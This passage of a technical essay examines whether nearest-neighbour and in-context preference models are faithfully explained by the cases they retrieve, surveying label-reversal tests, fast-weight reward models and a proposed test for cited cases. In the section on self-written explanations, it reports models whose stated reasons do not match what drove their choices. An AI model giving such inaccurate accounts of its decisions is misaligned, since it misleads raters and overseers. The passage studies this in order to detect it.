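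### What a voting model has to satisfy

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, argue that classifiers such as nearest-neighbour voting are faithful by construction. A known set of training examples determines each prediction, so a system can explain the prediction by showing them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such arguments untested. Researchers once regarded attention weights, which control how a network combines parts of its input, as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on them. For a case-based preference model, the argument needs four premises:

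1. The verdict depends only on the retrieved cases, their labels and their weights.
2. The explanation shows every case that the model used.
3. The reader can see why the cases count as similar to the new pair.
4. The encoder does not already contain the verdict.

A weighted vote satisfies the premise about cases, labels and weights once the designer fixes *k*, the similarity measure and the rule for ties. The explanation should include these settings because a different *k* can reverse the verdict. The premise fails if a language model reads the cases and then decides, and it is weaker if a person selects the precedents before the vote.

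The premise also fails if the vote only accompanies the model that makes the decisions. Su and colleagues stress that their vote replaces the final step of a neural network and can disagree with the original network, so the cases explain only the vote. A developer who lets a learned reward model decide and displays the nearest comparisons beside its scores has no guarantee that those comparisons explain the scores. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) found that the training examples most similar to an input differ from those that gradient-based methods, such as influence functions, identify as important to a trained model's prediction.

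*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adjusts similar examples for their differences from the new case, to try to make them faithful to a separate model. The idea comes from property valuation. Suppose a new house has 1,000 more square feet than a comparable one, which the valuer prices at $70,000, but scores two grades lower for build quality, at $30,000 per grade. The valuer adds $10,000 to the comparable's price. Fixed amounts like these can misrepresent a nonlinear model, so the method changes the comparable house into the new one in steps and tracks the model's predicted price at each step. In modelling and user studies, this gave more faithful explanations and more accurate user estimates than unadjusted examples or fixed adjustments. The method depends on named attributes such as floor area, which a text encoder doesn't provide.

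### Using five cases and showing one

In the running example, the nearest case disagrees with the prediction, so a display that showed only that case would give the rater a reason for the opposite verdict. Su and colleagues report a real instance of this. The statement to be classified opposed government services for people who cannot help themselves, and their vote labeled it benign. The nearest stored statement expressed much the same view of society's obligations but was labeled harmful, which was also the correct label for the new statement. Su and colleagues accept that a single case is not a faithful explanation of such a vote, though they think it can help people understand the error.

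They describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and brevity, which depends on how many cases the model uses and how many it shows. The running example allows four combinations:

| Cases used | Cases shown | Prediction | Choices on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | long | three long, two short |
| 1 to 5 | 1 | long | one short |
| 1 to 5 | 2, 3 and 5 | long | three long |
| 1 | 1 | short | one short |

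Showing all five cases is faithful, but each contains a prompt and two answers, so the rater has 15 texts to read. Using one case and showing it is faithful and brief, but the prediction then depends on a single choice, which may have been a mistake or reflected almost no preference.

Su and colleagues suggest choosing a subset of cases whose majority label matches the prediction, so that a shortened explanation does not contradict it. Cases 1, 2 and 3 would meet that requirement and still show a choice of short. Cases 2, 3 and 5 would also meet it, but they make a vote of 57% look unanimous. A rater who saw only those three would not know that the prediction was close, or that the most similar case favored the other option. Adding the tally, three cases to two, would take few words and show that the vote was close. The rater still could not inspect the two missing cases or ask why they were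 outvoted.

The trade-off would hardly matter if a vote among a few neighbours were as accurate as a vote among many. Su and colleagues got fairly similar results with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 neighbours. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found that the number of neighbours had little effect on accuracy in image classification. But both studies measured similarity inside a network trained on the same labels, which tends to give an input neighbours that all have the same label. In Chen and Zhang's moderation and toxicity tasks, one group's accuracy was still rising at ten cases.

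### Voting on a trained encoder

*Wrapper Boxes*, an earlier paper on text classification, tests the voting argument more directly than any study of preferences. One of its two data sets, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements that people rated for toxicity. Su and colleagues reduced the ratings to toxic or benign and used 6,980 statements for training and 940 for testing. The other, e-SNLI, has about 549,000 pairs of sentences for training and 9,824 for testing. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

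They trained three language models on each task in the usual way. They then took a vector for every text from the layer before the final classifier and replaced that classifier with an equal vote among the five nearest training examples. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the original models and the vote.

| Language model | ToxiGen, original | ToxiGen, vote | e-SNLI, original | e-SNLI, vote |
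|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85 | 81.59 | 90.28 | 90.39 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | 83.73 | 91.75 | 90.98 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 81.38 | 90.85 | 90.23 |

The vote's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's in all six comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But their decisions sometimes differed even when their accuracy was similar. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the vote detected 68.3% of toxic statements, compared with 73.9% for the original model, but its accuracy was similar because it raised fewer false alarms.

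Su and colleagues then looked for training examples whose removal would flip each prediction. For the vote, they went through the neighbours from closest to farthest, removed those whose label matched the prediction, and recounted after each removal. They compared this with two other simple classifiers and with logistic regression, a trained linear model, all on DeBERTa's vectors. For logistic regression they used the two search methods of Yang, Jain and Wallace, which use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing examples. The table gives the share of test predictions that actually flipped after removal, and the median number of examples removed in those cases.

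| Classifier | ToxiGen, flipped | ToxiGen, median removed | e-SNLI, flipped | e-SNLI, median removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 89 |
| Logistic regression, single pass | 27.13% | 51 | 0.39% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, iterative | 26.49% | 33 | 0.11% | 2 |

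The vote's perfect score is to be expected, because the search recomputes the real vote after every removal and stops when the verdict changes. It succeeds whenever the data contain enough examples with another label. The search is harder for logistic regression because every training example affects the weights, and the effect of a removal has to be estimated before retraining can confirm it. On e-SNLI, the two searches for logistic regression took about 3 and 15 minutes per prediction, while the search for the vote took less than a second.

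The baselines were also poorly suited to the tasks. Yang, Jain and Wallace designed their methods for two labels, but e-SNLI has three. In ToxiGen, benign statements outnumber toxic ones three to one, and the methods had already performed poorly on unbalanced labels. With vectors from the language model BERT, the methods flipped 72% of predictions about film reviews but only 8% about essay grades, where only the top tenth of essays counted as good. Su and colleagues reproduced broadly similar results on the original data sets, so a faulty copy of the method is unlikely to explain the low scores. The comparison does establish that the effect of a deletion is far easier to trace through a vote than through fitted weights.

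The median of 211 deserves more attention than the 100%. Only five statements voted on each prediction, yet flipping a typical prediction required removing 211. With two labels and five equal votes, a prediction flips when three of the five nearest statements disagree with it. A removal set of 211 therefore means that 213 agreeing statements were closer to the new statement than the third disagreeing one was. For at least half of the ToxiGen predictions, the majority would have stayed the same if the five statements that voted had been deleted and the next five had voted instead.

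### Seeing why the cases count as similar

A rater can read every case that determined a prediction and still misunderstand why the model made it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that people traditionally regard nearest-neighbour models as self-interpretable, but that neighbours with many features may be too complex to understand. It therefore looks for explanations in terms of features, such as a set of features that guarantees the prediction.

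Vectors from a neural network make the difficulty worse. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, demonstrated this with ProtoViT, which classifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with stored image patches. They replaced the stored bird patches with patches from car photographs, chosen because the network's vectors for them were close to those for the originals, and retrained the model briefly. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate of three versions, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the least accurate. In one prediction, the most important match was between a bird's eye and a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

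The car patches produced those predictions, so displaying them would be faithful to the computation, but it would not tell a birdwatcher anything useful about why the bird belongs to its species. Baniecki and Biecek argue that ordinary bird patches give a false sense of understanding, because people see a resemblance and assume that the network uses the same one. They deliberately manipulated an image model, so their result shows that a model can stay accurate when its cases are meaningless, but not how often cases are meaningless in practice.

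Raters can make the same mistake with preference data. A rater who sees an earlier choice about cooking beside a new question about cooking will probably assume that the two were matched by subject, but the encoder may have responded to bullet points in both long answers. The rater could check by removing the bullet points from the new answer and retrieving again. If different cases appear, the formatting mattered. This is a small version of the standard in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, since it tests whether the explanation lets the rater predict the model's behaviour on a related input.

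How similar the retrieved cases look to a reader also depends on which layer of the network the designer uses to measure similarity. Dong, Boström and colleagues took vectors from each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image classifier and ran a nearest-neighbour vote on them. For a photograph of a blue car, early layers retrieved images with similar colours, and middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The last layers mostly retrieved other cars, but some looked quite unlike the one in the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the most varied of the three data sets, the vote matched the original network's accuracy at two late layers. On the simpler sets of handwritten digits and clothing, middle layers did best, so good accuracy does not always require cases that look unrelated to the input.

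### When the encoder has already decided

Late layers retrieve cases of the same class because training has taught the network to group them. This leads to the most serious objection to the voting argument. If the encoder has already sorted inputs by verdict, the retrieved cases faithfully explain the vote but not the earlier sorting that determined its result.

The encoder in *Wrapper Boxes* had learned from every training label. Su and colleagues removed examples from the vote but left the encoder unchanged, and they acknowledge that neither they nor Yang, Jain and Wallace examined how deletions would alter the vectors. A deleted statement could no longer vote, but it had already helped determine which other statements were close together. The label-reversal test also misses this influence. Reversing the labels of the five voters flips the verdict whatever the encoder has learned, because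 the vote is counted with the new labels.

The cluster-centre classifier shows how well the encoder had already separated the texts by label. It groups the training vectors into as many clusters as there are labels, two for ToxiGen and three for e-SNLI, and gives each new text the label of the nearest centre. On ToxiGen, its accuracy was within one point of the original model's for all three language models. On e-SNLI, it lost 2.82 points with BART, 0.84 with DeBERTa and 0.12 with Flan-T5. With DeBERTa's vectors for ToxiGen, one cluster held 5,154 benign statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other held 1,671 toxic statements and 129 benign ones. Almost 98% of the training statements were therefore in the cluster that matched their label before any vote.

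In such a space, a statement's position nearly settles the vote among its five neighbours, which also explains why it took so many deletions to change the result. If someone asks why the model called a statement toxic, the five cases show that the encoder placed it among toxic statements, but they offer only hints about why the encoder placed it there.

Some of the apparent evidence that similar cases explain predictions has the same weakness. Gu and colleagues took the 100 training examples most similar to a test sentence, trained a new model on those alone, and compared its prediction with the full model's. On a set of film-review sentences, the two agreed 98.6% of the time, compared with 28% when the new model was trained on 100 random examples. But the similarities came from a model trained on the labels, so most of the 100 similar examples probably had the predicted label, and a model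 trained mainly on one label will tend to predict it. Gu and colleagues also left out test sentences that the pretrained model usually classified correctly after training on 100 random examples. They reasoned that such predictions may not depend on any particular training example, in which case no list of cases could explain them.

Su and colleagues also tried vectors from four larger language models without training those models on the tasks. Voting directly on these vectors could severely reduce accuracy, so they first fitted a logistic regression to the labels and then measured similarity between its outputs. With two labels, as in ToxiGen, each output amounts to a single score for how toxic a statement is. The nearest cases are then the statements with the closest scores, whether or not they have anything else in common. The vote reached 77% to 82% accuracy on ToxiGen, well above the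 56% to 72% that the language models achieved when simply asked, but most of that accuracy came from the regression.

Explanation methods often deliberately measure similarity inside a trained network. Poché and colleagues report that distances between raw inputs reveal more about the data than about the model, so a method for explaining the network has to use the network's own vectors. In a case-based preference model, however, the rater's recorded choices should determine the prediction, so an encoder that has already learned from them is a drawback.

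When a general-purpose encoder was not trained on the rater's choices, the model can learn the rater's preferences only from the stored labels. The encoder's vectors may reflect length, politeness or accuracy, and so separate the answers this rater likes from the ones the rater dislikes, but only the labels record whether the rater prefers the longer answer or the shorter one. A rater who deletes a case therefore removes that choice from the whole system, and the deletion and label-reversal tests cover everything the model learned from that rater.

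Using a general-purpose encoder is likely to make retrieval worse. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) compared ways of finding relevant passages in a user's history and found that general semantic similarity favours surface resemblance over evidence about the preference. Its own method, which scores a passage by how far it shifts a language model towards the correct response, had the best average accuracy. The advantage was smaller on PrefEval, a benchmark where users often state their preferences outright. Recorded choices between two answers are rarely that explicit, so a general-purpose encoder will probably do worse on them.

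A designer could train the encoder on other people's comparisons and keep it fixed for the new rater, much as Barreto and colleagues did with their reward features. Other people's tastes would then influence which comparisons count as similar, while the rater's own labels would still determine the vote. The rater could delete any of those labels completely, but could not remove the notion of similarity that the encoder learned from the group. If most people in the group cared about tone and this rater cares only about length, the model would keep retrieving comparisons that match in tone. The rater would see five of their own past choices that did decide the prediction, but were retrieved for a similarity that doesn't matter to them.

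## When a language model reads the retrieved cases

A weighted vote counts the labels of the retrieved cases, but a language model that reads the cases in its prompt doesn't have to. A few words among several hundred record which answer the rater chose, and they may affect the model's output a lot or hardly at all.

### Other routes to the same verdict

Suppose a developer puts the five cases of the running example in a prompt, followed by the new pair of answers. The model might predict the long answer because the rater chose the long answer in three of the five. But it might have made the same prediction without any cases, because the people whose choices shaped its training liked detail. It might also use the cases but not the choices in them. If the rater's earlier questions were all about basic cooking, the model could infer that the rater is a beginner who would welcome a fuller answer,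 and that inference would be the same if every choice were reversed.

The rater would see the same five cases whether or not the model relied on their labels, but correcting a label would change the prediction only if it had. High accuracy doesn't show that the model relied on the labels either, since a model can often predict a rater's preferences correctly from the subject of the questions or from what most people like.

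### Reversing the labels

Wang and colleagues tested this on reward models they had trained with users' past comparisons in the prompt. Each prompt contained four labelled comparisons from one user. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of the four, left the answers unchanged, and checked whether the model now predicted the opposite choice for the new pair.

A reversed history doesn't always imply a reversed preference, so Wang and colleagues kept only the reversals that did. They could check this because their users were simulated. In one data set, each user always prefers either the more helpful answer or the more honest one. Suppose the four original choices fit only the honest type, and the four altered ones fit only the helpful type. If the two types disagree about the new pair, the correct prediction has changed. Wang and colleagues discarded a reversal if no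 simulated user could have made the altered choices, or if some user who matched them would still have made the original choice for the new pair.

The *flip rate* is the share of initially correct predictions that changed after a valid reversal. A model that followed the labels perfectly would score 100%. The average across three data sets and two models was 14.05%, so about six in seven of these predictions stayed the same when the evidence supported the opposite answer.

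On the data set with two types of user, adding the examples raised accuracy on the training data from 48.44% to 97.06% for one model and from 49.55% to 99.81% for the other, so the models had not ignored them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models used the content of the comparisons, perhaps including which questions a user had asked before, but not the relation between the chosen and the rejected answer.

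On new pairs, however, the same two models reached only 53.33% and 51.88%. Each training item came with four comparisons drawn from a shared pool of 100. That pool allows about 3.9 million combinations, so almost every one of the 7,516 items had a unique combination, and the models may have learned to recognise individual items by it. They would then be using the examples, but in a way that could not help with a new pair.

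Wang and colleagues instructed the model, in both training and testing, to treat the labels as the evidence of the user's preferences, but this did not solve the problem. With two types of user, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98%. With four types, its flip rate fell from 20.82% to 8.17%, and its accuracy fell from 60.46% to 58.80%.

The models were very small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the simulated users followed fixed rules. The four comparisons were drawn at random, so the test doesn't show what a model would do with the cases most similar to the new pair. A close match might make the label easier to apply, or it might give the model more content to rely on instead of the label.

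### Larger models and other tasks

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, used a related design, in which either answer could be better depending on the user's history. Off-the-shelf language models did poorly at inferring preferences from that history. Fine-tuning, which Jin and colleagues call almost necessary, improved models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, likewise train a language model to infer a user's reward function from a few labelled comparisons, and report that training on synthetic preferences carries over to real users. But Wang and colleagues' models had also been trained with histories in the prompt, so such training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the labels.

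Larger models respond more to reversed labels in ordinary text classification. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight labelled examples before each new text. On film-review sentences, its accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with every label reversed. The model followed the reversed labels on about half the sentences and used the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative" on the rest. Reversing a single example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks.

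Another of Krishna Kumar's results shows that examples can help even when their labels are wrong. The task was to decide whether two questions were paraphrases. The model was right 40.6% of the time without examples, 78.4% with eight correctly labeled examples, and 71.6% with eight examples whose labels were all reversed. Most of the benefit must have come from something other than the correct labels, such as the format of the task or the kind of question involved. A developer who saw only the rise from 40.6% to 78.4% could easily have attributed it to the labels.

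Size is only part of the explanation. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models, including some with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn classification tasks with swapped labels from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples. Those tasks applied one swapped rule to every item, whereas a model given four comparisons from a rater has to work out what the rule is, because the answers in each pair differ in many ways.

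Models can also follow labels too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples with the same label, followed by an item from the other class. No model got more than 12% of these items right. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was 86% accurate with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were the same, and 0% when all eight were. In a smaller model, the middle layers represented the correct answer almost perfectly, but later layers overrode it.

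Liu's result suggests that the order of answers in the retrieved cases may distort preference predictions. If the rater's chosen answer always comes first, a model asked to name the first or second answer may just repeat "first". Its prediction would then depend on the labels in those cases but not on what the rater liked.

### Writing comparisons into temporary weights

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues take the comparisons out of the prompt and use them to adjust some of the model's weights. These *fast weights* start from the same values for every user and change temporarily for each one. The method raised the average flip rate from 14.05% to 77.81%.

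To make the adjustment, the model processes both answers in a past comparison and takes an internal vector at the last token of each. Call these vectors *k⁺* for the chosen answer and *k⁻* for the rejected one. From *v_r*, the list of weights in the reward model's final layer, the method derives a direction *v*, which stands for "higher reward". It then changes the fast-weight matrix *W* so that vectors like *k⁺* produce more output along *v* and vectors like *k⁻* produce less. After *m* comparisons, the matrix is

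$$W_u = W_0 + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} v\,(k_i^{+} - k_i^{-})^{\top}$$

where *W₀* is the shared starting matrix and η sets the size of each step. Reversing a label swaps *k⁺* and *k⁻* and so changes the sign of that comparison's term. The model can't read the answers and overlook the label, because the label determines the direction of the adjustment.

Now take a new pair of answers *a* and *b* with vectors *k_a* and *k_b*. The *reward margin* *M* is the score of *a* minus the score of *b*. For a network with a single adjusted block whose output goes straight to the final layer, Wang and colleagues show that the change in an answer's score is *v_r*ᵀ(*W_u* − *W₀*)*k*. Subtracting this quantity for *b* from the same quantity for *a*, and inserting the sum above, gives

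$$M(W_u) = M(W_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i = \eta\,(v_r \cdot v)\,(k_i^{+} - k_i^{-})\cdot(k_a - k_b)$$

Each past comparison contributes one term. If *v* points broadly the same way as *v_r*, the term is positive when *a* differs from *b* the way the chosen answer differed from the rejected one. Apart from the constant in front, the term is Houlsby and colleagues' preference kernel, with an inner product as the similarity measure. The adjusted model therefore starts with a margin and adds a similarity-weighted vote over all the user's comparisons. The matrix stores only the total, but a system that keeps the individual vectors can compute every term.

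Suppose *a* is the long answer, the starting margin is 0.90 in its favour, and four comparisons contribute as follows.

| Part of the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting margin | +0.90 |
| Comparison 1 | +0.50 |
| Comparison 2 | −0.20 |
| Comparison 3 | +0.30 |
| Comparison 4 | −0.10 |
| Total | +1.40 |

Deleting the first comparison lowers the margin by 0.50, to 0.90. Reversing its label lowers the margin by twice as much, to 0.40. If these terms were displayed, the rater could see how each comparison affected the prediction and what a correction would do before making it.

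The starting margin comes from the shared model, and the rater can't edit it. In this example it is 0.90, which is larger than the four contributions combined. Reversing all four labels changes their total from +0.50 to −0.50, but the final margin is still +0.40, so the model still predicts the long answer. With a starting margin of 0.30, the same reversal would give −0.20 and change the prediction. In the single-block analysis, a full reversal changes the prediction only if the comparisons together outweigh the starting margin. An explanation that listed only the comparisons would omit the main reason for the prediction.

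In the full network, the sum is only approximate. Wang and colleagues adjust a block in every sixth layer, so a change in an early block passes through later nonlinear layers and alters the vectors *k_a* and *k_b* that the later adjusted blocks receive. The effect of one comparison then depends on which others are present, and subtracting its term no longer gives exactly the prediction the model would make without it. Leaving the comparison out and running the model again does give that prediction. This is practical because the adjustment takes one forward pass and no backpropagation. Scoring a batch of 32 samples took between 2.4 and 4.7 seconds, while fine-tuning the model for each user took six to ten times as long.

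Moving the comparisons into weights doesn't ensure that the model uses the labels. When Wang and colleagues trained the fast weights to predict text instead of separating chosen from rejected answers, accuracy on the data set with two types of user fell from 75.40% to 50.12%, no better than guessing.

### How accurate prompted models are

The table gives the accuracy Wang and colleagues report on new pairs, in percent, first for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and then for the 1-billion-parameter model. PersonalLLM simulates each user as a different weighted mixture of ten reward models. MRM, the strongest competitor in most settings, fine-tunes a small number of parameters for each user.

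| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| MRM | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| Temporary weights | 75.4 / 74.5 | 64.0 / 64.6 | 61.3 / 62.5 |

Comparisons in the prompt added between 1.6 and 6.1 points. The temporary weights did better in every column, though on PersonalLLM they still got nearly four in ten pairs wrong. The gap between the two methods was widest where the users split into two types. The smaller prompted model also hardly ever changed its prediction after a reversal there.

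Dong and colleagues retrieved cases by similarity, which makes the arrangement they tested the closest to a case-based preference model. Their prompted model performed close to chance and did worst of the personalisation methods they compared on all three data sets. Two data sets were synthetic, and the third contained five annotators' real choices between summaries of Reddit posts. On the third, all the other methods performed about equally well.

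They blame the limited ability of a 7-billion-parameter model to pick up subtle preferences from a prompt. Two features of the design may also have contributed. The competing methods had trained on the users' comparisons, while the prompted model was given only three. And retrieval selected cases with similar Reddit posts, not cases with similar differences between the summaries. The result is stronger evidence against this way of using retrieved cases than against retrieval itself.

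Results for larger models and real users are somewhat better. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues used choices from two sources in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025): Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries. They kept only pairs on which several automated judges disagreed, which makes the task harder. The table shows percent accuracy for Llama models of three sizes.

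| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no history | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Prompted, with past comparisons | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Shared reward model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

Past comparisons did not help the smallest model, but they improved the largest by 5.3 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The gain on PRISM is well outside the margin of error, while the gain on Arena is less certain. A learned reward model with no information about the individual user still did better in every column, though it had the advantage of training on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources.

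The way Ryan and colleagues chose their examples also limits what we can conclude from the gain. The model first tried to predict and explain each of the rater's past choices. The researchers discarded the choices it predicted wrongly, built several sets of examples from the rest, and kept the set that gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Each example included the model's explanation of the choice. This procedure would tend to exclude choices where the rater's taste differs from the model's predictions, which is where a precedent would be most useful.

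Two related tasks fit the same pattern. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) predicted how each of four annotators would label the logical relation between two sentences. A 4-billion-parameter model was right 47.2% of the time without examples, 53.5% with 50 of the annotator's past labels and explanations in the prompt, and 63.8% after training a small set of extra weights on that annotator's record. With models of 70 and 235 billion parameters, prompting came closer to training on several measures. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied writing text for a user instead of predicting choices, and found that examples in the prompt beat every reward-guided method for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Examples can help for many reasons, few of which would make them precedents.

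### Similar examples and representative ones

A case-based preference model retrieves the most similar cases because those are the plausible precedents. A language model might do better with examples that give a fuller picture of the rater. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches in a competition on predicting individual annotators' labels. Each prompt included ten examples the annotator had already labelled. One approach picked examples similar to the new item, with a penalty for near-duplicates. The other sampled examples regardless of similarity, so that their mix of labels matched the annotator's whole record.

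They had reasons to doubt that choosing examples by similarity would work well. Sentence encoders mostly match wording and topic, while annotators often apply habits that have little to do with topic. Some annotators' records are also too short to contain a close match. Each cell in the table gives the error in predicting individual annotators, first with similar examples and then with examples that cover the annotator's labels.

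| Task | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, six-point scale | 0.175 / 0.172 | 0.205 / 0.201 | 0.226 / 0.227 |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.294 / 0.300 | 0.375 / 0.392 | 0.392 / 0.399 |
| Paraphrase, eleven-point scale | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Logical relation between sentences | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.22 |

Similar examples did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but no difference exceeded 0.02. The last two tasks had test sets of only 50 items each, so the differences there may be noise.

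The irony task is the most relevant to preferences, because a comparison also has two possible labels. Ignatev and colleagues note that with two labels, matching the annotator's mix is practically the same as choosing at random. Choosing similar examples instead of random ones reduced the error by between 0.006 and 0.017. If choices between answers behave the same way, a language model would get most of the benefit of a rater's record from having any part of it, and little more from having the nearest cases.

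The models did pick up general habits. One annotator of paraphrases used the middle score, 0, far more than the others, and the models tended to do the same when predicting that annotator's scores, but not those of two annotators who rarely used it. A model can learn about the rater from an example that conveys such a habit, but the example gives it no reason for deciding the new item in particular.

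If representative examples prove more accurate than similar ones, a developer faces a conflict between prediction and explanation. The prompt would contain ten varied choices, and none of them might resemble the new pair. Labeling them "similar choices you made" would be false, and showing the nearest cases instead would display cases the model never received. The developer could accurately present the ten as a sample of the rater's record. The rater could then check whether the sample was fair, but would have no particular choice to dispute. Because the differences in accuracy are small, a developer who wants precedents could keep selecting cases by similarity and probably lose little accuracy.

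### Asking the model which cases it followed

A language model can also write its own explanation of a verdict, such as "I followed cases 2 and 3, where you chose the more detailed answer." It cites cases as a court does, but it doesn't have to follow them. It writes both the verdict and the explanation, and the two may not agree.

The best recent evidence on such accounts comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

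$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% closes 9 of the 30 missing points, which counts as a gain of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore carry some information about the model that an outsider with the same question and answer would lack.

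Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one scenario about an out-of-control car, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the pedestrians' sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least informative on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

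None of these questions came with retrieved cases, so we can only guess how well the results carry over to cited precedents. Choosing between two answers on a rater's behalf may be closer to a moral dilemma than to a diagnosis, since neither the choice nor the dilemma has an agreed list of measurements to refer to. But a citation is easier to check than a principle. If the model cites cases 2 and 3 and really followed them, reversing their labels should affect its choice more than reversing the labels of cases it didn't cite.

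### A test for cited cases

A developer can run that check on any model that reads cases in a prompt, whether the citations come from the model's own explanation or from a display of the retrieved cases. For example, the prompt might hold ten of the rater's comparisons and the explanation might cite three.

1. Run the model on the new pair without any cases, to find out what it would have predicted anyway.
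2. Run it with all ten cases, several times if its answers vary, and record the probability it gives each answer as well as the verdict. Arrange the cases so that the chosen answer comes first in about half of them.
3. Delete the three cited cases and run it again.
4. Restore them, reverse their labels, and leave the text unchanged.
5. Replace them with three other comparisons by the same rater, chosen at random, in which the rater's choices went the same way.
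6. Repeat the deletion, reversal and replacement on three of the uncited cases, also chosen at random.

The comparison with random cases is essential. Suppose that reversing the labels of the cited cases changes 30% of the verdicts, but reversing the labels of three random cases changes 28%. The model would then be using the labels in general, and we could learn almost nothing from its citations about which ones it used.

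| Result over many pairs | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Reversing cited cases changes far more verdicts than reversing random ones | The rater's choices in the cited cases helped to decide |
| Deleting or replacing cited cases changes verdicts, but reversing them does not | The model used the content of the cases and ignored the choices |
| No change to the cases matters, and the verdict matches the one without cases | The model followed its own preference |
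| Cited and random cases matter equally | The labels count, but the citations don't identify which |

Reversal is harder to interpret for a real rater than for a simulated one, because no rule determines what the real rater would prefer after the change. One solution is to test pairs for which the reversed labels leave little doubt. In the running example, reversing cases 2, 3 and 5 makes the short answer the choice in all five cases, so a model that follows the labels should predict short. But unanimous labels also led Liu's models to copy without regard to content. Mixing the order of the answers guards against this, because the short answer then appears first in some cases and second in others.

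Changes in probability are worth recording because a strong starting preference can hide the cases' influence. If reversing the cited labels lowers the probability of the long answer from 95% to 70%, the verdict stays the same even though the labels affected the prediction. A rater who corrected one of those cases would see no change in this verdict, but might see one in a later comparison where the model's own preference was weaker.

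## Deleting, relabelling and adding cases

A rater can correct the model by deleting a case, relabelling it so that it records the other answer as the winner, or adding a new one. If the verdict comes from a weighted vote, the rater can calculate by hand whether a correction will change anything, which isn't possible when a language model reads the cases. The three edits differ in how far they move a verdict and in how many other verdicts they change.

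### What each edit does to the vote

In the running example, the long answer wins 2.00 to 1.50. Suppose the rater wanted the short answer and blames case 2, which records a choice of the long answer and has a similarity of 0.80.

Deleting case 2 takes 0.80 away from the long answer, but case 6 moves up and adds 0.45. The long answer still wins, by 1.65 to 1.50.

Relabelling case 2 moves its 0.80 to the other side, and the short answer wins by 2.30 to 1.20.

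The rater could also leave case 2 unchanged and add a case that records a choice of short for the new pair. This case has a similarity of 1.00 to the pair and replaces case 5 in the vote. The short answer then wins by 2.50 to 1.50. An added case can lose even on the pair it records. If the other four cases had all been choices of long, they would have outvoted it by 3.00 to 1.00, and the model would have contradicted the rater's recorded choice. A designer can prevent this by letting an exact match decide alone.

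Case 2 also votes on every other pair that has it among its five nearest cases. Suppose case 2 came from a request for detailed instructions, and another prompt asks how to change a bicycle tyre. Of the five cases nearest to the tyre pair, case 2 (similarity 0.90) and one other (0.70) favour long, while three (0.60, 0.50 and 0.40) favour short. The sixth-nearest case (0.35) favours long. The case that the rater might add has a similarity of only 0.30, so it doesn't vote on this pair.

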